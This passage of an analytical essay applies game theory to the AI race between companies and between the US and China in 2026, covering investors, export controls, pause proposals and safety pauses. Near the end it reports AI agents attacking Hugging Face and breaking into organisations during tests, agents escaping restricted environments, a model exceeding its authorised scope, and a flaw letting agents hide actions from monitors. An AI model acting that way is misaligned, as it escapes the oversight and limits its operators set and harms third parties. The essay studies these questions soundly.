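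If AI companies all slowed down together, their finances would look quite different. Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the computing power that serves its customers. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, of which only $2.4 billion served paying customers. The other $6.5 billion, about 40% of revenue, presumably went mostly to research and training. Part of this spending is meant to keep up with competitors. If a pause bound every company, they would no longer need that part, or could sell the spare capacity.

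Even a company with no interest in safety might therefore do better commercially under mutual restraint than in a race, which would put R above P. David Sacks, a co-chair of President Trump's council of technology advisers, made a hostile version of this argument in September when he accused the leading companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law and form a cartel. However, Anthropic reports that each new version of Claude has increased its sales. If customers are spending more because the models keep getting better, a joint pause would also stop the growth that the companies' commitments depend on. Whether the companies are in a commercial deadlock probably depends on how much of that growth would continue without new models, which nobody outside the companies can say.

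### What investors have punished

In September, when Amodei called for slower development and rivals agreed with him, stock markets fell sharply in response, according to the World Journal editorial, which gives no figures. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares at the time, so the fall must have been in other companies' shares. Chip makers and cloud companies sell to all the competing AI developers and would lose sales in any slowdown, whoever was ahead. The editorial also reports that Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, opposed the idea. These suppliers would rather see all the developers race than all slow down, and some of them, including Nvidia, Google and Amazon, are also investors in Anthropic.

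Slower growth has had a clearer effect on the AI companies' own valuations. In October, some current and prospective investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). They had just seen figures that showed growth slowing. OpenAI also reduced the size and target valuation of its latest funding round.

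Investors reacted less to a delay made for safety. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had pushed back the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and the company's shares rose about 7%. Tech Trenches, which is sceptical of the announcement, points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was a response to the news. The prospectus had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, and six weeks is a short time. The episode shows that investors will tolerate a small delay by a company whose sales are growing quickly, but not that they would tolerate a real pause.

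Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out a structure in which its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. The law also requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to weigh its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly against its shareholders' profits. The founders could therefore accept a commercial loss that an ordinary board would have to defend, and investors could do little to stop them by voting. But Anthropic has $901 billion of commitments and will need to raise money again, and investors can refuse to lend to it or buy its shares. At a valuation of $2 trillion, they were paying about 25 times its annual sales at October's rate, a price that makes sense only if sales keep growing fast.

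### Racing or shared opportunity

The large AI companies have all increased their spending at the same time. Meta wants to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, SpaceX has agreed to a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers, and Google is also looking for new capital. The companies may be racing each other, or each may have separately noticed that customers want more AI. Economists have also had to tell these two explanations apart in older industries.

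*Racing to Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) uses data on individual research programmes at ten large drug companies. In a race, a company's spending on one type of drug should respond to what its rivals spend on that type. After Cockburn and Henderson allowed for scientific advances that made a field more promising for everyone, they found that spending was only weakly correlated across companies. A company's research was also more productive when its rivals' research went well, which suggests that the companies were learning from each other.

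In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) found behavior closer to racing among makers of computer disk drives in the 1970s and 1980s. The companies that trailed the leader were the most likely to improve their products. A shared opportunity alone would not explain this, because the leader had it too.

AI has features of both industries. Research ideas spread quickly, as they did between drug companies, which is partly why leads are short. But customers can compare two AI models in an afternoon, much as buyers could compare two disk drives. The trailing company also seems to strain harder. OpenAI spent much of 2026 trying to catch up with Anthropic, cutting its prices sharply and moving into business software. Its commitments to the end of the decade equal about 15 years of its present sales, while Anthropic's equal less than six years of its own. However, OpenAI made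 many of those commitments in 2025, when it was still the larger company. Its losses also come partly from serving more than a billion people a week, of whom only about 8.5% pay.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives Boeing as an example of a company trying to catch up. Under pressure to match Airbus, Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max aircraft, and people died as a result.

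Anthropic's recent spending looks more like a response to demand. Its revenue for each dollar spent on computing rose from 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. In the first nine months of 2026, its computing and infrastructure expenses rose by 329% while its revenue rose by about 1,200%. If it were spending mainly to frighten or outrun a rival, its expenses would be more likely to grow faster than its revenue.

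But these totals combine computing power for serving customers, which has to follow demand, with computing power for training, which could follow either demand or rivals. A proper test would follow Cockburn and Henderson and look at training alone, project by project, around events that affected one company but left the common opportunity unchanged. OpenAI's disappointing GPT-6.2 is such an event. If competitors cut their training budgets in the following quarters, those budgets had depended on OpenAI. If they changed nothing, the budgets were more likely driven by demand, or by a wish to win whatever rivals did. Companies publish too little for outsiders to run this test now, and with so few companies, it would take years to give a clear answer.

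If the drug industry's pattern held for AI, both explanations of the race would need revising. Companies would be pursuing the same opportunity, each at a pace that depended little on the others. Reassuring them about their rivals would change almost nothing, and "we can't stop because they won't" would be a poor description of their reasons.

### The fear of investing too little

Executives often defend their AI spending by arguing that investing too little is riskier than investing too much. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than that of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made the same argument in September 2025, while accepting that his company might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars.

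Pichai argued that building too many data centres would cost Google little, because they last a long time and it could use spare ones elsewhere in its business. That argument would hold even for a company with no competitors. Only Zuckerberg gave a reason that is clearly about racing. He was worried about being out of position if superintelligence arrived early, so his concern was the stakes and who gets there first.

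This fear of missing out is itself a belief, since nobody has seen the prize Zuckerberg had in mind. One could therefore object that evidence of large commercial payoffs really supports the belief explanation. But the belief is about the stakes, and trust in rivals would not remove it. A company convinced that superintelligence will make its first owner permanently dominant has a reason to keep racing even after its rival stops, because it then has a better chance of winning.

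A small chance of a permanent lead is enough to keep such a company racing. In the invented market above, a four-month lead was worth 12, so a sprint that cost 30 to win it would lose money. But if there is also some chance that the lead becomes permanent and is worth 500, the sprint pays for itself once that chance is above about 4%. Evidence that leads have been short so far would hardly change the mind of an executive who thought the chance was 10%, because past leads were not of the kind that might become permanent.

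Anthropic gives investors a version of this argument. According to thezvi, its core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning that its AI systems would improve their own successors, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A prospectus is a poor guide to what a company expects, though, because lawyers want every possible risk in it. Some evidence also suggests that the loop does not produce lasting leads. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, but OpenAI still matched Anthropic's models within months. That may change if AI systems start choosing the research as well as writing the code.

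Acting on such a belief can also make the belief harder to give up. A company that expects to need $452 billion of computing power by 2030 signs contracts for it, and then has more to lose by slowing down, even if its expectation was wrong. Its rivals can see the contracts and reasonably conclude that it will not stop.

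## What the United States and China stand to gain, and what they do

An AI company that falls behind can win its customers back a few months later with a better model. Governments fear that a country that falls behind might not be able to catch up, because the leader could use its advantage to stop it. The argument that security makes racing the dominant strategy rests mostly on this fear.

### The security case

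Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper describes two kinds of advantage that a state might win. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals without neutralising their nuclear weapons, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys their infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could neutralise those weapons too, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile launcher or by intercepting missiles in flight.

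Hendrycks and colleagues think a state might reach a monopoly through an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into a year. A rival that started six months later would be five years of progress behind at today's pace.

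American officials tend to stress the danger of losing. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President J. D. Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI under Chinese control. It also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend). Both men were describing S, the payoff for holding back while a rival races.

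How much danger a state will accept depends on how bad it thinks S is. Suppose it is sure that its rival will race and that it can win if it races too, and that victory is worth 1 and loss of control 0. If coming second to a careful rival is worth 0.5, the state should race only if it thinks the risk of losing control is below 50%. If coming second is worth nothing, it should race at any risk short of certainty. If the rival's project is just as dangerous, the risk is the same whether or not the state races, so it doesn't affect the choice, as in RAND's model. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, likewise describes ignoring the risk as the rational move in a winner-takes-all race.

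Hendrycks and colleagues compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think it might lead some governments to accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

They also dismiss a voluntary moratorium, for two reasons. The first is about payoffs. Armed forces want the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid, so a state would gain by racing while its rival held back. The second is about beliefs. Without verification, each side would fear that the other was working in secret, and so would keep racing. If the second were the only reason, good enough inspections could stop the race.

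Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine code and commands inside a facility and report only whether it was building a destabilising model. They call the idea speculative, but it would address the risk of exposing secrets, which makes governments refuse inspectors.

### What the threat of sabotage does to the payoffs

Hendrycks and colleagues do not recommend a sprint to superintelligence because they think a rival would sabotage any state that tried one. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The rival could begin with spying and hidden tampering, then move to open cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, and finally to missiles. Putting a large data centre underground to protect it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and insiders and hackers could still reach it.

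*The Manhattan Trap* treats the threat of attack as a reason not to start a race. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to preserve that threat. Each side would make clear which steps would provoke what response, place its data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them.

The threat can turn a prisoner's dilemma into another game. In the first section's matrix, R is 4, T is 5, P is 2 and S is 0. Suppose a restrained state has some chance of disabling a racing rival's project. If it succeeds, the racer gets 1 and the restrained state gets 3, slightly less than under mutual restraint because of the resulting crisis. P stays at 2 for simplicity.

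| Chance that sabotage succeeds | T | S | Game | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| 30% | 3.8 | 0.9 | Assurance game | 85% |
| 50% | 3 | 1.5 | Assurance game | 33% |
| 70% | 2.2 | 2.1 | Restraint is dominant | Not needed |

A state that holds back can still stop a racing rival through sabotage, which makes racing less attractive and restraint less risky. If sabotage is reliable enough, neither state needs to trust the other.

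This kind of deterrence requires each side to believe that the other is able and willing to attack. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that it works only if the important governments already believe in it, and that some may not. They also expect it to be temporary, because better algorithms and training spread over many sites would eventually end the reliance on a few huge data centres, leaving less to attack. If projects became secure against hackers, only the threat of missile strikes could deter them, and a mistaken report about what was happening inside a building could start a war.

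Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that MAIM already described the position of the AI superpowers. That is doubtful because Anthropic and OpenAI have signed about $1.2 trillion of commitments to around 2030, which investors would be unlikely to accept if they expected foreign governments to disable the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that the threat applies to a bid for dominance, not commercial services, but the same data centres can be used for both.

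### Doubts about the prize

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether being first would give a state control over its rivals. The advantage may depend on the size of the lead. If AI develops through a series of levels, a state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A lead of 15 levels would be hard to build while rivals can steal models. Security at AI companies is generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only level five can stop the most determined state spies. Military power also depends on having large numbers of weapons, and robotics has advanced slowly. An intelligence recursion could still produce a huge lead, but it would also make the state more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case it would gain nothing from being first.

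They use a payoff matrix to try to show that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. They then lower mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers of a race, and racing alone to 3 because the prize may be smaller. With these values, racing is as good as restraint against a restrained rival and better by 1 against a racing one. A state should therefore still race unless it is certain that its rival will show restraint, and even then it would be indifferent. The argument works only if the value of racing alone falls below 3. It probably should, because the matrix subtracts nothing for the danger of racing alone. If that value were 2, restraint would be the better choice for a state that thought its rival more than 50% likely to show restraint too.

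Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, object to the idea of a race because AI has no finish line. A state could keep its lead for good only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission. They think politicians who talk of winning should have to defend that aim openly.

They argue that, short of conquest, knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead to last. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining how it worked. The release still showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Companies also copy rivals by training on their models' answers. Anthropic says that three Chinese developers did this with Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct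 more than 16 million exchanges.

In RAND's model, leaks reduce the loss from coming second. In the earlier example with a catastrophe cost of 1, if leaks raised the value of second place from 2 to 7, the extra prize from racing would fall from 1.6 to 0.6. The prisoner's dilemma would then become an assurance game with a threshold of 60%.

Some technologies have not leaked. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leads have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. AI depends on those chips, so an American lead in hardware could outlast a lead in models. Racing can also be rational without a finish line, since a state, like a company, may want to be six months ahead every year.

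The political scientist Jeffrey Ding goes further in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity shift the balance of power mainly through how widely countries use them, and that inventing them first matters less. If this also holds for AI, a country gets most of the benefit from having good AI, even if its rivals have it too. T would then be close to R. The two countries would lose little by slowing frontier development together, because businesses, hospitals and armies would take years to make full use of the models they already have.

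### Is China racing?

Some of China's official plans fit Ding's view well. The "AI Plus" plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, published in August 2025 sets targets for the use of AI. It aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. An older State Council plan, from 2017, aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That goal is about leadership, but it doesn't mention a decisive weapon or a sprint.

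Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found in 2025 that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment supported the view that it was racing to AGI. They add that governments were spending little on the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that anyone could download many leading models, all of which would be unlikely in a real race.

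American advocates of racing see China differently. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay was widely read in Washington, wrote that China could still compete. Statements by Chinese companies lend this view some support. Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has told Chinese interviewers that his company's goal is AGI.

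The lack of a Chinese government project is weaker evidence than it seems that China is not racing. The American race also began between companies, and by the same standard the United States was not racing in 2025 either. If private firms build AGI, a government can take an interest later.

Spending is hard to interpret too. The $53 billion in Alibaba's plan is about an eighth of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend on computing by around 2030. That could mean that Alibaba is not in a hurry, or that it would spend more if the United States did not restrict the chips that Chinese companies can buy.

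According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip. He said Chinese buyers had ordered few of them while they tried to develop their own, and he thought they were probably many years behind. A country that expected AGI to settle everything within two or three years would presumably buy every chip it could. China seems to be accepting slower progress now in exchange for independence later. However, Bessent had reason to present American policy as a success, and Chinese companies could also rent better chips in data centres abroad.

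The evidence therefore suggests that the Chinese government mainly wants AI to be widely used, while a few Chinese companies want AGI. This makes China roughly a fast follower. If Chinese developers advance partly by copying American models, as Arbel and Tokson argue, an American slowdown would slow them somewhat too, whatever Beijing wanted. They would still catch up, and we can't tell from their present conduct what they would do after that.

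If American officials wrongly think that China is sprinting towards a decisive weapon, belief accounts for more of the race than their language suggests. Their mistake would resemble the Cold War belief in a missile gap. The belief could also become true, since Chinese leaders who see the United States racing for dominance may decide that they need a programme of their own.

### What the two governments did in 2026

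At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping spoke about the danger of losing control of AI. According to World Journal, he called for monitoring AI systems for dangerous behavior, spotting new risks early, keeping mechanisms that guarantee human control and writing international rules for advanced AI. The newspaper suggests that China's leaders have their own reason to worry, since misuse of AI could cause unrest and weaken the Communist Party's hold on power. Xi also promoted open-source AI and offered to help developing countries, and he said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

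Neither government welcomed Amodei's September call for pacing, meaning a deliberate slowdown. President Trump insisted that American development could not stop, because stopping would give China the lead. China rejected the idea in official settings as a delaying tactic by American AI giants. World Journal reports both responses second-hand and does not name the Chinese officials.

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Trump posted that day that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said that AI should always be under human control. They agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that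 the White House called the technology "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and Beijing called it AI.

Five days later, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to police themselves, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It covers only how the companies manage risk and does not limit how fast they develop AI.

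In November the two governments cooperated on AI and fought over chips in the same week. On the 16th, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. China's state news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

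The new chip rules do not seem to respond to faster Chinese development. Treasury and Commerce officials had disagreed about chip policy. Beijing threatened countermeasures. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, said the summit would not change America's basic choice to compete, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The two presidents expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

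### Would either state slow down if the other did?

Neither government has faced a rival that verifiably slowed down, so the most direct test of what drives the race has not happened. Trump said he refused to slow down because China would take the lead. That is a reason not to stop alone, and he could give it in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma.

His speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen is more informative. He said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". A global rule would also bind China, so fear of being the only country to stop doesn't explain this objection. Taken at face value, the objection suggests deadlock, in which a player refuses even a rule that really restrains everyone.

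Trump may doubt that anyone could enforce such a rule on China. But he also called the technology "almost completely good" in the same speech, which suggests that he may think the danger is small. In RAND's model, mutual restraint is better than mutual racing only by the size of the shared danger, so a president who thinks the danger is small sees little to gain from even an agreement that works perfectly. His estimate of the danger would then be the belief that matters most, and better evidence might change it, though reassurance about Chinese intentions would not.

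China's call for international rules proves little, since a country that is behind has good reason to favor rules that bind the leader. Its reaction to pacing is a better test, but it could have two explanations. Chinese officials may not trust the American companies to really slow down, or they may think that a real slowdown would keep China in second place.

A hypothetical example illustrates the second worry. Suppose that winning is worth 10 and coming second 2, and that China has a 40% chance of winning if both countries race but a 20% chance if both slow down and the leader keeps its advantage. Ignoring the dangers of AI, China expects 5.2 from the race and 3.6 from the slowdown. It would prefer a joint slowdown only if that reduced the expected harm from AI by more than 1.6, whereas the leader would gain from one even if AI were perfectly safe. If the country in second place received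 6 instead of 2, China's threshold would fall to 0.8. An offer to share the benefits of AI could therefore do more to persuade China to slow down than a promise to stop.

Export controls push the other way, because they make second place worse for China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a state that believes in racing has two priorities, to avoid slowing itself and to slow its competitors. American policy in November 2026 served both. The controls do not prove that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that feared China's intentions would also want to limit China's access to chips. But a leader racing only from fear should ease off as its lead grows, and Bessent showed no sign of this. He described Chinese chipmakers as probably many years behind, yet said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in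 cyberattacks. The controls may also make a future agreement harder to check, because if China builds its own chips, the location tracking that Hendrycks and colleagues propose for American chips will reveal less about what China is doing.

The agreements the two governments reached don't require either to slow down. Keeping humans involved in military decisions limits how a state uses AI, but not how fast it develops AI. Bessent told CNBC that the agreement had nothing to do with competition. Compliance with a rule on human involvement would also be hard to verify, since an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer considered an attack or just approved what the software proposed.

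The incident channel could matter more, if both sides use it honestly. A shared account of a serious accident would give them some of the common knowledge that, as described earlier, makes restraint easier. Bessent also expected the governments to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government appears to have asked for a way to check how fast the other is developing these models, which it would need if it wanted a joint slowdown.

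According to NDTV, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge. Trump has two years left in office, and William Yang, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, expects Democrats in the new Congress to press for stricter chip controls from January. Even if the two presidents trusted each other completely, China would still have to guess what the next American government would do.

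## How AI companies act when a rival slows down or offers to

AI companies have come closer than either government to facing a rival that slows down. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work for days or weeks at a time, and the heads of most leading companies proposed slowing down together. These events are not a clean test of how companies respond to a rival's slowdown, because most of the pauses followed a company's own accidents and no company publishes how fast it is training its next model. But companies' costly decisions, and what rivals did next, are better evidence of payoffs than promises are.

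### Rules that depend on rivals

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must have before it builds more dangerous models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would now continue without adequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

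Other companies already had similar conditions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in 2025, lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first announce the change and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework says the company's adoption of some measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

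OpenAI's condition makes sense only if a second careless developer adds little to the danger from the first. RAND's model assumes this. If each extra racer adds to the danger, OpenAI could seldom use the exception honestly. The exception also lets the least careful developer set the standard for the rest, much as the lowest effort set everyone's pay in the student groups.

A company in a one-off prisoner's dilemma would have no reason to keep burdensome rules just because its rivals kept theirs. These clauses therefore fit an assurance game or a repeated prisoner's dilemma better, but they are weak evidence because a company can write a rule that it expects never to constrain it. Anthropic's version is slightly more informative because it lets the company slow down only when it is well ahead, as a company racing out of fear would. But a company that far ahead would also have less to gain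 from racing, whatever it feared.

Anthropic's conduct that month went in the opposite direction from its policy, because it had begun to hold back Mythos, which could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost 20 years. Anthropic probably lost much of its lead through the delay, so its rivals evidently kept going, as companies that are behind would in any of the games.

### From the July letter to the September essay

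In early June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, citing Axios. Anthropic did not offer to pause first. According to a summary published by Fudan University, the reasoning was that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer, and that a useful pause would have to cover well-funded laboratories in several countries and include effective verification. This reasoning implies that S, the payoff from stopping alone, is lower than P, the payoff when no one stops, which is true in all three games.

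In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development. Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording.

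Axios called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma because everyone might be safer if all slowed down, but anyone who slowed down alone would lose. That description fits an assurance game equally well. The two games differ in whether a company would gain by racing while the others held back, which neither the letter nor the Axios report addresses.

The letter commits nobody to slow down, so it provides almost no evidence about payoffs. It may have had more effect on beliefs. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. Researchers at each company can now see that hundreds of their counterparts share the worry. But the researchers don't control the companies, and the most worried employees were presumably the most likely to sign.

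By early September, OpenAI was using similar language, saying that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes" (quoted in the summary of Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). If OpenAI meant this, its belief about the stakes had changed, though its trust in rivals may not have.

Three days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing down for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. He thought a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He proposed giving safety work time to keep up, without halting training.

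His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

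Anthropic committed to taking the first step regardless of what others did, but did not commit unconditionally to slowing down. A company in either an assurance game or a repeated prisoner's dilemma might divide the plan this way, acting alone where it would lose little and waiting for others where it would lose a lot.

The first step still has some value as evidence. Letting evaluators in shortens the time during which Anthropic could secretly cheat on an agreement, which reassures its rivals but gives Anthropic no information about them. A company would do this alone if it expected others to follow, or if it gained in some other way. Amodei has described a gain in recruitment. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A rival that copies the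 practice to protect its own recruitment doesn't need to trust Anthropic.

### What the replies committed rivals to

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman wrote that he agreed and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

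Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If companies kept developing but released less, each would know less about the others' progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing becomes harder to sustain the longer a company can hide its progress.

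Altman's promise is the clearest case in 2026 of one company matching another's step. Verification is useless to a player in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, so two competitors that let inspectors into their laboratories are probably not in one. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the inspectors can see. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi judges that the companies are doing something useful but have given less access than they promised, to protect their intellectual property.

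METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported in October that a pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes. The review looked at security, whereas checking that a company was keeping to an agreed pace would require seeing its training plans, which are among its most valuable secrets.

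Altogether, the exchange over evaluators is moderate evidence against a one-off prisoner's dilemma and no evidence against a repeated one.

ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with the call, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointing to a model that Meta had held back on its own. His argument works for faults that hurt the company responsible. A developer whose model leaks customers' data will lose those customers, so it has reason to delay even if its rivals don't. But the argument fails for a disaster that harms everyone, because the developer bears only a small part of the harm.

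Meta also had a commercial reason to object, since it was behind and a slower pace for everyone might have kept it there. Nvidia's opposition is very weak evidence about whether AI companies prefer R or T, because Nvidia supplies those companies and doesn't choose a pace of development itself.

### Pauses that followed accidents

Several companies did more than talk. The table lists the slowdowns of the second half of 2026 for which dates are public.

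| Company | What it stopped | How long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, August | Security tests run with outside parties, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Its models broke into three organisations during tests |
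| OpenAI, September | Training and other work with its most capable models | Until 1 October | A research model got limited internet access |
| OpenAI, late September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next main model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

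OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the August pauses. Reuters reported the shelved release, citing the Wall Street Journal.

The first four can be explained without referring to a rival. Suppose a company is in the first section's prisoner's dilemma, where T is 5, R is 4, P is 2 and S is 0, and discovers that its agents can break out of their test environment. If it keeps training them before fixing the fault, it expects to lose 3 from lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Racing is now worth 2 if the rival holds back and −1 if the rival races, while pausing is worth 4 and 0, so pausing is the dominant strategy. Once the company fixes the fault, the expected loss disappears and racing is dominant again.

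A company's reason for ending a pause is therefore better evidence of its motives than its reason for starting one. A company that paused out of trust would watch its rivals and resume if they didn't pause too. In September, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, cut off internet access and resumed training after a pause of at most 11 days. Its rivals' conduct does not seem to have affected the decision either way, as one would expect if OpenAI paused to avoid harm to itself.

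OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits the same explanation. An agent that exceeds its instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, and OpenAI soon moved on to GPT-6.2. There is fairly strong evidence that these pauses were about avoiding harm to the company itself, but they provide little evidence about whether OpenAI is in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma the rest of the time.

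They do weaken the claim that even a brief stop is too damaging for a leading company. OpenAI later said that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", which it had reason to emphasize, but the company survived and has not reported losing its position because of the pause. For pauses of a week or two, the payoff from stopping alone (S) may not be much lower than the payoff when no one stops (P).

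### Did anyone follow?

*Coordinated pausing*, written years earlier by Alaga and Schuett at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a joint response for when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The developer stops certain work, the other participants are told and pause related work, and everyone resumes only when adequate precautions are in place. The attack on Hugging Face was the sort of event the scheme was designed for. Amodei accepted the principle in September when he wrote that every leading company should "act as if OAI-HF [the Hugging Face attack] had happened to them".

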